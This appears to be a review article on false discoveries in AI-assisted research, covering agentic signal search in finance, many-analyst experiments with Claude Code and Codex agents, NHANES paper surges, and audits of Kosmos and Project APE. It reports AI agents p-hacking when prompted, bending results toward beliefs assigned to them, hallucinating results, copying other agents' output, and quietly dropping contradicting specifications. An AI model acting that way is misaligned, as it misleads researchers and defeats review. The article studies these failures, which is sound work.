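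Liu and colleagues held back no years of data because they wanted to study how the agent reasons and revises, and thought a split would weaken that evidence. But an agent that saw results only up to 2000 would still leave a full record of its reasoning. Researchers could then use the following 24 years to test whether signals from the fifth and sixth generations predicted returns better than those from the first. Liu and colleagues call such a design a natural next step and advise sceptics to treat the surviving signals as promising candidates until then.

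Another way to measure the fitting would be to run the whole loop on returns shuffled among companies, so that no accounting signal could predict them. About 2.5% of first-generation proposals should then succeed in the predicted direction, and any later rise would come from fitting alone. Liu and colleagues did run shuffling tests, and nearly all of the 38 signals passed. But they shuffled the data for each finished signal and recalculated its t-statistic, which does not account for the search that found the signal. Their comparison with 113 "placebo" signals does not help much either, because many of the placebos are variants of real predictors. The placebos had an average absolute t-statistic of 2.83, and none of the 38 signals beat the top 5% of them.

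### The case for a complete record

Liu and colleagues argue that AI is most useful in finance when people design the environment and the agent searches within it. In their system, people choose the data, the permitted formulas and the tests, and the agent cannot relax the standards when its ideas fail. Every formula is short enough for an economist to read and criticise. The system also records each proposal with its predicted direction, reason and result.

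The record includes 103 proposals that were too weak, 8 that were significant in the wrong direction and 10 that did not run. The census of 316 published factors had no such list of failures. Counting both the agent's proposals and the earlier signals tested without AI, Liu and colleagues had 365 distinct tests and could correct for that number. A reader can also see from the record that UltimateAlphaComposite came at the end of seven rounds of revision. Someone who saw only its formula might take it for a single good idea.

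Novy-Marx and Velikov see a related benefit in tools that make it easy to test thousands of signals, because other people can just as easily use them to repeat the tests and try additional ones. They published their code, prompts and all the generated papers, and they recommend that researchers disclose how they used AI. Liu and colleagues have promised to release their code and data.

The count of 365 is still too low because it leaves out the decades of research on the same stocks that shaped the model's training and guided the researchers when they picked eight of 28 possible pairs of themes. It also doesn't reflect that the agent chose some tests in response to earlier results. With a complete record, another researcher can see which earlier results led to each proposal, but she still needs returns that the agent has not seen to find out whether the final signal works.

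## Different conclusions from the same data: AI agents as analysts

The agent in Liu and colleagues' experiment chose its own formulas, but a fixed program tested them all. An AI research assistant usually chooses the test as well. It decides whom to include, how to measure the outcome, what to control for and what the results mean. Several teams have given many agents the same data and question to see how much the answer depends on these choices, and whether the person instructing the agents can steer them toward a preferred answer.

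### Three sources of bias

Suppose the inventor of the memory-training app asks an agent to analyze her exam data. If she tells it to keep trying until the app looks effective, she is asking it to p-hack. Even if she gives no hint of what she wants, forking paths can lead one run to find an effect and another to find none.

She might also mention that she invented the app, and the agent might then choose analyses or word its conclusions to please her. Researchers call this sycophancy, though *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term has no consistent definition. People use it for agreeing with a user's false claim, for excessive praise and for withholding corrections. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) distinguishes an analyst's ability to reach correct conclusions from the stability of those conclusions when irrelevant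 cues change, and the inventor's hopes are such a cue.

It is hard to tell these apart in human research because researchers' motives can't be observed directly. With agents, experimenters can write the instructions themselves. Neutral instructions reveal the forking paths, and asking an agent to find evidence for a hypothesis tests its willingness to p-hack. Adding a belief to the instructions comes close to testing for sycophancy, but most of these experiments tell the agent that it holds the belief itself, which is not quite the same as testing whether it tries to please a user who does.

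### How much human analysts disagree

In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams analyzed the same data to test whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they are, and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (nearly three times the odds).

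Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same dataset to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. The organisers catalogued the teams' choices in detail, but 95.2% of the variance in their estimates remained unexplained, as Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) note in *ForkSCOPE*.

George Borjas and Breznau later compared the teams' results by their views on immigration. Teams that opposed immigration tended to report that it lowers support for welfare, and teams that favoured it tended to report the opposite. The original study had found only a weak link between beliefs and results. The teams' beliefs were also not randomly assigned, so other differences between the teams could account for some of the gap.

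Studies like these take a lot of work. In finance, 164 teams tested six hypotheses on the same market data, which took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of labor.

### Agents with neutral instructions

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, repeated the finance exercise with 150 Claude Code agents, 100 using the Sonnet 4.6 model and 50 using Opus 4.6. Each agent estimated how six features of trading in a large S&P 500 fund had changed from 2015 to 2024. The data came from the New York Stock Exchange and covered 2,516 trading days in about 7 billion rows. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. The agents worked in isolated containers because, in trial runs without containers, some agents had found and copied the others' output.

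The table gives the median trend for each feature and the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the estimates. The last two columns give the choice that mattered most and how much of the variation between agents it explained by itself.

| Feature | Median trend, % a year | Interquartile range | Most influential choice | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 5.8 | 10.7 | Dollars or number of shares | 95% |
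| Quoted spread (gap between buying and selling prices) | −6.2 | 0.4 | Logarithms or raw values | 88% |
| Price impact (how far a trade moves the price) | −10.3 | 10.3 | Type of measure | 62% |
| Volatility | 3.1 | 0.5 | Logarithms or raw values | 21% |
| Market efficiency | −0.1 | 2.4 | Signed or absolute values | 17% |
| Realised spread (what dealers earn after prices move) | 4.8 | 5.3 | How to weight trades | 14% |

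Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. Both can be right, because the fund's price rose over the decade and fewer shares could change hands for more money. Among agents that made the same choice, the interquartile range shrank from 10.7 points to at most 0.25. This kind of disagreement is harmless if each report is clear about what was measured, but it lets anyone who wants to write about rising or falling volume cite a respectable analysis.

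The results for market efficiency are more troubling. Many agents measured it by autocorrelation, the extent to which one price change predicts the next. Within that group, the choice between signed and absolute values, which few readers would notice in a methods section, moved the median from +1.6% to −0.6% a year.

A single agent's standard error is a poor measure of this spread. For four of the six features, the interquartile range was more than three times the median agent's standard error. Among the human finance teams, the interquartile range and the median standard error were about the same size.

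Agents built on the same model also tended to choose the same methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio. When Gao and Xiao gave the task to 35 OpenAI Codex agents, 34 measured volume by counting shares, and the interquartile range was only 1.7 points. A laboratory that ran only Codex could easily mistake that agreement for a robust result. Human teams also used methods that no Claude agent tried. All 150 Claude agents fitted a linear trend, whereas 58% of the human teams calculated relative changes. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged the agents to fit trends.

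Gao and Xiao then tested whether the agents would converge. Written reviews from other AI agents led 42% of the agents to change a measure, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. Next, each agent saw the five top-rated reports. Within the groups that converged on a measure, the spread fell by 80 to 99%. Much of this convergence looks like imitation, because agents switched in both directions. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most of the switching should have been toward it.

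### Asking for a particular result

In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Samuel Asher and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions in which agents analyzed data from four published papers. Miao and colleagues report that standard instructions or a hint about the expected direction shifted the estimates only modestly, but explicit prompting could get agents to inflate them as a p-hacker would. Miao and colleagues call this jailbreaking, the usual term for getting around a model's trained restraints.

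A larger experiment directly compares the effects of telling agents that a hypothesis is plausible or implausible with those of asking them to support it. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used three datasets: the red-card data, a randomised trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and American election surveys that record television viewing and political views. They fixed in advance the quantity every agent had to estimate, so the agents could not disagree by answering different questions. Four models worked under five kinds of instruction. One was neutral, two described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, and two asked the agent to look for support, one mildly and one aggressively.

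The experiment produced 4,946 runs. A separate AI auditor read the full transcript of each one, including the code and intermediate results, and looked for invented output, estimates of the wrong quantity and other serious faults. In pilot runs, some agents had reported hallucinated results, and others had recalled the published red-card findings without analyzing the data. The auditor passed 3,303 runs, or 67%.

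| Instruction | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis described as implausible | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Hypothesis described as plausible | 22% |
| Look for support | 53% |
| Look for support aggressively | 57% |

Support for the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical ones, depending on the dataset. The gap persisted among the runs that passed the audit, though it was smaller than among all runs. It was largest for the randomised trial, so random assignment did not prevent analytical choices from affecting the conclusion. Most of the change came from asking the agent to search, while calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

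In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found that such a request can change the conclusion without changing the estimates much. They gave the immigration data to Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and to Codex with GPT 5.5. Each agent completed 20 runs under each set of instructions, and every run included a written plan, an analysis and a conclusion. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy in 2 of 20 runs, and Codex did so in 3 of 20. The rate was similar among the human teams in the original study, where 8 of 72 reached that conclusion.

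Alizadeh and colleagues then asked the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code now supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, but the average share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 19% to 26%, a change that could be due to chance. Codex barely responded, supporting the hypothesis in 5 of 20 runs.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to missing decision rules. Under neutral instructions, 11 of its 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates must be negative and significant. Under the confirmatory instructions, only 8 plans did, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule supported the hypothesis. But the paper's totals imply that at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule also supported it, while none of the 11 did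 under neutral instructions. A written rule therefore gave little protection once the agent had been asked to find support. In a few runs, the agent adopted a looser rule or stretched the threshold, once accepting p = 0.10.

A user can also get the preferred answer without pressuring the agent. If 10% of neutral runs support a hypothesis, as with Claude Code here, someone who repeats the analysis ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one supportive report. Each agent would have worked honestly, and the p-hacking would consist entirely of the user choosing which report to keep.

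### Giving agents opposing beliefs

Miao and colleagues assigned AI agents opposing beliefs about four questions, and each agent fitted a hundred specifications and reported one. On immigration and support for welfare, and on coffee and health, the two groups of agents disagreed about the direction of the effect. On social media and teenagers' mental health, and on gut bacteria and body weight, one group believed in an effect and the other doubted it. Each belief was held by 20 agents, for a total of 160. The researchers told all the agents to analyze the data rigorously and told none to look for a particular result.

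On all four questions, the reported results moved towards the assigned beliefs. In the immigration study, agents estimated how support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The two groups' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points between human teams with opposing views, so the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap (using unrounded figures). The agents' gap is large compared with a typical result. Across the thousands of specifications that agents tried and that passed review, the median estimate was a fall of only 0.17 points, so at least some agents must have reported results far from the median.

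The average Z-statistics of the two groups of agents, which are interpreted like t-statistics, differed by 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. People reading the agents' reports would therefore see opposing conclusions, each with apparently strong statistical support.

Miao and colleagues repeated the experiment after shuffling the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link between immigration and attitudes to welfare. The agents still disagreed in line with their beliefs, by 0.8 points on average. This gap was smaller than the one in the original data, perhaps because real differences between countries give an analyst more patterns to choose from.

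According to their records, agents with opposing beliefs got almost the same average results on every question in the first of the ten rounds. Their results diverged as they explored further. For instance, two agents fitted nearly identical simple regressions and both found that immigration was associated with slightly lower support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration views took this as evidence for its position. The agent with the opposing view reasonably suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and decided to control for them. The agent that welcomed the result did not raise this concern.

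Over many rounds, such reactions led the agents to different methods. Specifications that used the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) mostly gave negative results, while those that used the flow of new arrivals more often gave positive ones. The odds of using flows in a specification were about 2.2 times as high for a pro-immigration agent as for an anti-immigration agent. Across all the recorded choices, agents tended to favour those that suited their beliefs.

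Selection happened at the end, when each agent chose what to report. On every question, the reported results matched the assigned beliefs more closely than the average result from the last round did. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially, and they need different remedies. Requiring an agent to report the average of everything it tried would stop it from picking the result it preferred, but the average would still depend on which analyses it had chosen to try.

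### Why two experiments disagree about beliefs

Alizadeh and colleagues also told agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. This had almost no effect on the average estimate, which was −0.008 standard deviations without the belief and −0.007 with it for both Claude Code and Codex. Conclusions in favour of the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. With so few runs, these increases could be due to chance or reflect a moderate real effect.

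Both teams used survey data from the same international programme and asked nearly the same question, but their designs differed in several ways.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two opposing beliefs | One belief against no belief |
| When the agent was reminded of the belief | Before every round | Only at the start |
| Course of the analysis | Ten rounds of ten specifications, each planned after seeing earlier results | A written plan, then an analysis with no set rounds |
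| Estimate compared | The one specification each agent reported | The average of all specifications in a run |
| Main models | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 |

Two opposing beliefs should produce a wider gap than one belief compared with none. The belief that Alizadeh and colleagues used may also have had little room to change the results. In Miao and colleagues' collection, 71% of specifications gave negative estimates, so an agent told to expect a negative effect would often find one without trying.

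Averaging all the specifications hides which results each agent chose to report. If two agents fitted the same hundred models but chose to report different ones, Miao and colleagues' measure would show a gap between the agents, while Alizadeh and colleagues' would show none. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents' written conclusions also changed little, and those do depend on which results an agent emphasises.

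The repeated rounds may matter more. Miao and colleagues' agents also showed almost no effect of belief in the first round. The gap appeared once they had results to react to, and the instructions reminded them of their views each time. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents wrote a plan before the analysis and received no such reminders. Bertran and colleagues' agents also did not have to work through repeated rounds with reminders, and they responded only modestly to being told that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible.

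Bertran and colleagues had also fixed the quantity to be estimated, but this probably doesn't explain the small effect, because the gap between beliefs remained when Miao and colleagues fixed it too. The gap also remained when they replaced Claude Code with Codex running GPT-5.4, so it was not specific to one company's model. However, the newer models that Alizadeh and colleagues used may be harder to sway.

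No experiment has yet changed these features one at a time. A simple start would be to repeat the ten-round design but state the belief only once. The answer matters for everyday use. Mentioning a view in one request is similar to Alizadeh and colleagues' design. If a researcher spends an afternoon with an agent, criticizing some results and welcoming others, her behavior is closer to the repeated reminders in Miao and colleagues' design.

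### What a reviewer can see

Miao and colleagues tested whether peer review would catch analyses that lean towards a belief. They gave reviewers a summary of each agent's reported specification, covering the outcome, sample, control variables, model and standard errors in about as much detail as a published paper provides. The reviewers judged whether the analysis contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy.

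An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses, or 86%. Its pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing beliefs on any of the four questions. Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics then judged 40 of the analyses, three to each, without knowing that AI agents had produced them. Thirty-one of the 40 passed with at least two of their three reviewers. These reviewers often disagreed, so even they had no firm common standard for what counts as a serious error.

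Most of the individual analyses were defensible, so the reviewers were not necessarily careless. Miao and colleagues also reviewed more than 6,000 specifications that agents had tried on the immigration question. The 4,392 that passed included both significantly negative and significantly positive results. A reviewer who sees only one of them can check whether it is a reasonable way to answer the question, but cannot tell whether it was the agent's first attempt or one it picked from a hundred.

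Bertran and colleagues' auditor could read the whole transcript. It rejected more than half of the runs in which agents had been told to look for support, compared with about 22% of the others. The transcripts showed that agents given that instruction had searched through specifications and overstated their findings far more often. The two experiments are not a controlled comparison, since Miao and colleagues never asked their agents to search for a particular answer. But the auditor had direct evidence of selection that a reader of the final report would lack. Some of the steering still remained in the runs that passed the audit.

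The final report may also leave out choices that are visible in the code. Balaji and colleagues call these silent decisions and found them in a collection of agents' analyses of the red-card data. A fixed checklist can miss choices too. Balaji and colleagues note that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs did not fit the categories prepared for them. Miao and colleagues propose a statistic called the m-value to show how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that agents could have run. They estimate it with a method they call Agentic Bootstrap.

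## False findings in AI-assisted research so far

In the experiments with AI analysts, researchers set up every run and could read the logs afterwards. Evidence from real research is less direct, because readers of a published paper rarely have such a record and often don't know whether AI helped produce it. This evidence also includes problems that don't necessarily make a finding false. A paper that cites a nonexistent study can still report a correct result, and a formulaic paper that repeats a previously reported association can still be valid.

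### Papers from one American health survey

The best-documented case involves the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which aims to interview and examine about 10,000 Americans in each two-year cycle. Its data are free and cover more than 700 variables in the latest release, and ready-made software can download and prepare them. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers that each linked one predictor, such as vitamin D, to one health condition.

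| Period | Papers found |
|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | about 4 a year |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to 9 October | 190 |

The search covered only papers with certain words in the title, such as "NHANES" together with "association" and "cross-sectional", so it missed many similar papers. Part of the rise may also reflect a change in how researchers write titles. The total number of NHANES papers grew more slowly, from 2,535 in 2022 to 5,182 in 2024 (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025, *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*).

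Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers, all but four of them from 2023 or 2024. Each paper reported a p-value below 0.05, and none corrected for multiple testing. Suchak and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which controls the false discovery rate even when the tests are correlated, to the 28 results together. Only 13 of the associations remained significant.

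The other 15 may still be true. The simpler Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would have kept all 28, because it keeps every result in a batch whose largest p-value is below 0.05. The stricter version divides the p-value thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/28, or about 3.9. This has the same effect as applying the simpler procedure to 110 tests, of which only these 28 were published. Researchers may well have tried that many predictors, but nobody knows how many they tried.

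Thirteen of the 28 significant p-values lie between 0.02 and 0.05. If all the associations were false and each had been tested only once, about 17 would fall in that range. If all were real and the studies had 80% power, about four would. The actual figure fits a mixture of real associations and chance results, although real but weak associations could also produce some of the high p-values.

An association can also be real without one thing causing the other. Maupin and colleagues found three NHANES papers that linked low vitamin D to depression. In a more careful analysis of the same survey, the link disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and access to food. The three simpler papers had 15 times as many citations.

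Suchak and colleagues also looked for selective use of data in 14 papers on the systemic immune-inflammation index, a measure calculated from blood cell counts. Ten left out some of the available years without justification. Two of the ten studied diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although both could have used 1999 to 2020. Choosing which years to include gives researchers more chances to find a significant result. But some of the ten left out only two years, and nobody has shown that the researchers tried other periods first.

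### How much of the surge AI explains

Suchak and colleagues inferred AI's role from the timing and from how easily software can automate this kind of paper. They did not check whether a language model had helped with any of the 341 papers. The rise had also begun before most researchers could have used one. The count reached 33 in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that November.

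Other causes probably contributed. The lead author was based in China for 2 of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 and for 292 of the 316 from 2021 onwards. Suchak and colleagues suggest that different career incentives in China may play a part, and so may paper mills, which sell low-quality or fabricated manuscripts to researchers. They do not allege that any individual paper came from a paper mill.

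A follow-up, *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026), examined 36 health datasets and found an unusual surge in papers about nine of them. In 2025 researchers published 23,005 papers about these nine, three times as many as in 2022 and 11,577 more than expected from the earlier trend. Papers that mentioned genomics, the comparison group, increased only 1.4-fold. Titles also became more uniform. Among papers using CDC WONDER, an American public health database, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69%.

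The 11,577 extra papers are not a count of false findings, since some datasets released new material during the period, which would attract legitimate research. Papers using NHANES rose above their trend in 2023, and those using the American database of drug side effects did so in 2024. This looks more like researchers copying successful templates from one dataset to the next than everyone responding at once to a new tool, though language models would make the templates quicker to use. Spick and colleagues could not distinguish paper mills from individuals working with language models. The growth came from more than one country, and for TriNetX, a network of patient records, it came mostly from the United States.

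Many of the new papers repeat one another. Maupin and colleagues found 411 NHANES papers that shared a predictor, an outcome and a national population with at least one other paper. There were 12 such papers in 2022 and 198 in 2024. In one year, six papers reported on the link between chronic kidney disease and the oxidative balance score, a measure of diet and lifestyle. All six used the same survey, so a reader who counts them as independent replications will be too confident in the result.

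The publisher Frontiers received 56 NHANES submissions in January 2023 and 286 in one later month, according to Mainous (2025) in *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science*. Frontiers and PLOS have since stopped considering studies that use only NHANES without additional research, Ide and Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*. Maupin and colleagues warn that such rules may divert weak papers elsewhere instead of reducing their number. The faster growth of papers using TriNetX and CDC WONDER in 2025 would be consistent with this, but Spick and colleagues saw no obvious sign of researchers abandoning the older datasets.

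### Volume and invented references

Surveys provide more direct evidence that researchers use AI. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026 and found that 81% had tried chatbots in their research and 20% had adopted agents that write and run analysis code. Users of coding agents posted more working papers, but they may have been more productive to begin with. Anthropic sells one of these agents.

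Studies that detect AI use from the text of papers can also overstate its effect on output. If a study dates a researcher's adoption of AI from her first paper with signs of it, she will always have published something in the month of adoption, so her output will appear to jump that month even if AI did nothing to increase it.

Checking AI output takes up part of the time AI saves. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking the output. Journal editors have to check submissions too. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that articles now sound better but "the underlying argument isn't quite there".

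Invented references are easier to count than false discoveries because anyone can look up a reference. AI Frontier's *100 Fake Citations Passed NeurIPS Peer Review* (2026) reports on a scan of 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, ran the scan and found more than 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers, about 1% of the total. These citations suggest that some authors did not check their text and that reviewers missed the errors, but the accuracy of a paper's references does not establish whether its findings are true.

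### The accuracy of Kosmos

Some developers have tested the claims their systems produce. Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research objective and runs for up to 12 hours. An average run includes 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature reviews, and produces three or four reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, extracted 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. They asked expert scientists to verify each statement without seeing the code or papers behind it. The published percentages correspond to the counts below.

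| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The data-analysis figure mainly measures whether Kosmos analyzed the data correctly. Repeating an analysis on the same dataset does not show whether a pattern arose by chance, so the false discovery rate could be higher than the 14.5% error rate suggests. The synthesis statements interpret the results, which makes them closest to what most people would call a discovery, and they were wrong most often. There were only 19 of them, so their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

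Mitchener and colleagues also present seven discoveries, three of which match findings that human researchers had already made. In one case, Kosmos and a human team analyzed the same measurements from cooled mouse brains. Their estimates for the 15 most prominent metabolites were almost identical (R² = 0.998), and both concluded that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. This agreement is good evidence that Kosmos can analyze data competently, but not that the finding would hold in other mice. The seven discoveries were chosen as highlights, so they do not show how often runs succeed.

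### An independent test in radiation biology

Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, had Kosmos propose hypotheses from three public datasets about the effects of radiation. If Kosmos claimed that certain genes predicted an outcome, they compared how well those genes predicted it with how well thousands of randomly chosen genes, or sets of genes, from the same data did. A claim passed if few of the random choices predicted the outcome as well.

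| Claim | Data | Result | Random choices that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-damage genes predict the response of p53, a protein that helps cells deal with such damage | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation suppresses a group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation activates another group | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
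| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.7% |
| The same twelve genes, judged by hazard ratio | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

Nusrat and Nusrat classed the p53 hypothesis as false. "Unsupported" would be more accurate, because four cell lines could hardly have settled the question. Four items can be ordered in 24 ways, and 18 of those orders give a rank correlation of at least 0.40 in either direction. Even a perfect correlation would have a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. Kosmos should not have presented the idea as a discovery, but the test does not show that the effect is absent.

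They considered CDO1 well supported, but not OGT. The strength of the evidence for CDO1 depends on how Kosmos chose it. A gene picked in advance would have only a 0.39% chance of doing so well by luck. But about 39 of the 10,000 random genes did at least as well, so a search through all of them would have found dozens of equally strong candidates. Kosmos had analyzed this dataset before proposing the gene. It also drew on the literature, which may have given it an independent reason for the choice, but only tests on new cell lines can show whether the correlation is more than luck.

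The prostate cancer result was ambiguous. The 12 genes beat about 98% of random sets on concordance, which is the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher score relapses first (guessing would give 0.5). They beat only about 63% on the hazard ratio, which describes how quickly the risk rises with the score. The hazard ratio is a less reliable comparison because it depends on the scale of each score, and Nusrat and Nusrat do not mention standardising the scores. They point out that many random gene sets can predict cancer outcomes if they include genes related to cell growth.

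The audit therefore ended with one success, one uncertain result and one failure, with the OGT claim also unsupported. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate, and the tests used data that Kosmos had already been given. But the audit shows that a simple comparison with random genes can expose a weak claim even when it has a convincing biological explanation.

### Economics papers without human guidance

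Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation) produces research papers on a much larger scale. *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) explains that David Yanagizawa-Drott launched it at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab because most policies are never rigorously evaluated. According to Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE*, Claude Code generates the ideas, downloads real public data, writes and runs the analysis, and drafts and revises the paper. Other models review the work, and every paper enters a tournament against published research. An AI judge picks the better of two papers without knowing which one AI wrote, so a win shows that the judge preferred the paper, not that its finding is true.

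The APE papers rely heavily on difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in places that adopted a policy with the change elsewhere. *AI One-Shot Papers* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) found that 64% of 592 APE papers used it or a close relative, whereas about 35% of comparable economics working papers mention it. The method is easy to run but requires careful choices about which places to compare and over what period, and those choices give an agent many possible specifications.

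In March 2026, the economist Scott Cunningham collected 651 of the papers and had an OpenAI model analyze them to see whether the agents had p-hacked (Digital Humanities Now, *Claude Code 35*). He found a cluster of t-statistics at 2, just past the usual significance threshold of 1.96, and concluded that the agents had p-hacked.

Cunningham withdrew the claim three days later. Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a digest of his newsletter, explains that he had calculated each t-statistic from the rounded numbers printed in the papers. For example, an estimate of 0.017 with a standard error of 0.012 has a t-statistic of 1.4, but a table with two decimal places shows 0.02 and 0.01, which give a t-statistic of exactly 2. Those printed numbers are compatible with any true t-statistic from 1 to 5. When he removed the t-statistics of exactly 2, his bunching ratio fell from 1.52 to 1.02, where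 1 would mean no bunching.

### What bunching can and cannot show

If nobody is aiming for a threshold, t-statistics should vary smoothly, with about as many results just above 1.96 as just below it. The test checks for a large excess just above 1.96 (p-values just below 0.05), which would suggest that something has favoured significant results.

Human economists' results do bunch just above the significance threshold, and the amount depends on the method. *Methods Matter* counted published test statistics within 10% of the threshold. In difference-in-differences studies, 25% more of them were significant than not. The excess was only 3% in regression discontinuity studies, which compare cases on either side of a cut-off, and randomised trials had none. On this evidence, the APE papers bunch less than one would expect from the method they use most, although the two sets of figures may not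 be directly comparable.

Bunching does not by itself prove p-hacking, because journals could also cause it by accepting significant results and rejecting others. But *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, by Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, found significant bunching in manuscripts when they were first submitted, so peer review cannot be the only cause. Authors may also have withheld weaker results. Rounding, as in Cunningham's first analysis, is another possible cause.

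The absence of bunching is even weaker evidence, because some p-hacking doesn't produce it. The research methods blog Data Colada simulated two kinds of p-hacking. In the slow kind, each new analysis changes the p-value only a little. A researcher might move from 0.08 to 0.06 to 0.049 and then stop, so results pile up just below 0.05. In the fast kind, each attempt is independent of the last, so the first significant p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.05. Both kinds raised the false positive rate from 5% to about 30%, but only the slow kind produced bunching.

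AI agents may leave even less trace. People tend to stop once they have a significant result because further analysis takes effort. At a cent or two per specification, an agent can run a hundred and report the strongest. If these were independent tests of an effect that does not exist, the lowest p-value would be below 0.007 half the time, well under the 0.05 threshold. Real specifications overlap, so the lowest p-value would typically be higher, but there would still be no reason for results to cluster at 0.049.

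Cunningham later found direct evidence of such searching in a separate experiment. He gave 300 Claude agents data on the minimum wage and nudged some of them towards a particular result. Personal Learnings reports that the logs show agents quietly abandoning specifications that contradicted the suggested direction. A bunching test of the final papers could easily miss this.

### A missing measurement

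No study has yet measured the FDR of AI-assisted research across a field. The NHANES studies count papers but don't establish which ones used AI, the Kosmos evaluations cover only a few reports, and the APE analysis tested for signs of p-hacking but not whether the findings were true. To measure the FDR, researchers would need to test a random sample of AI-assisted findings on new data. They would also need to test a similar sample of findings made without AI, because a high failure rate might be normal for the field.

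NHANES would be a practical place to start, since each survey recruits new participants. The data for 2021 to 2023 came out in September 2024, too late for the 28 depression papers to have used them. Anyone could now check how many of the associations in those papers also appear in the new data. Many of the papers analyzed long periods, with more participants than a single survey has, so the analysis would have to allow for some real associations failing the new test for lack of statistical power.

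## Stricter significance thresholds

The simplest safeguard against false discoveries is to require stronger evidence before calling a result significant. Software can apply a stricter threshold automatically, without new data. Choosing the threshold is difficult, since it depends on how many tests the researcher ran and how many true effects she is willing to miss.

### Ten p-values and three corrections

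Suppose an agent tests whether the memory-training app changes marks in each of ten school subjects and finds seven p-values below 0.05. The table lists all ten p-values in order, with the thresholds that three standard corrections set at the 5% level.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
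| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.029 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.350 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.740 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

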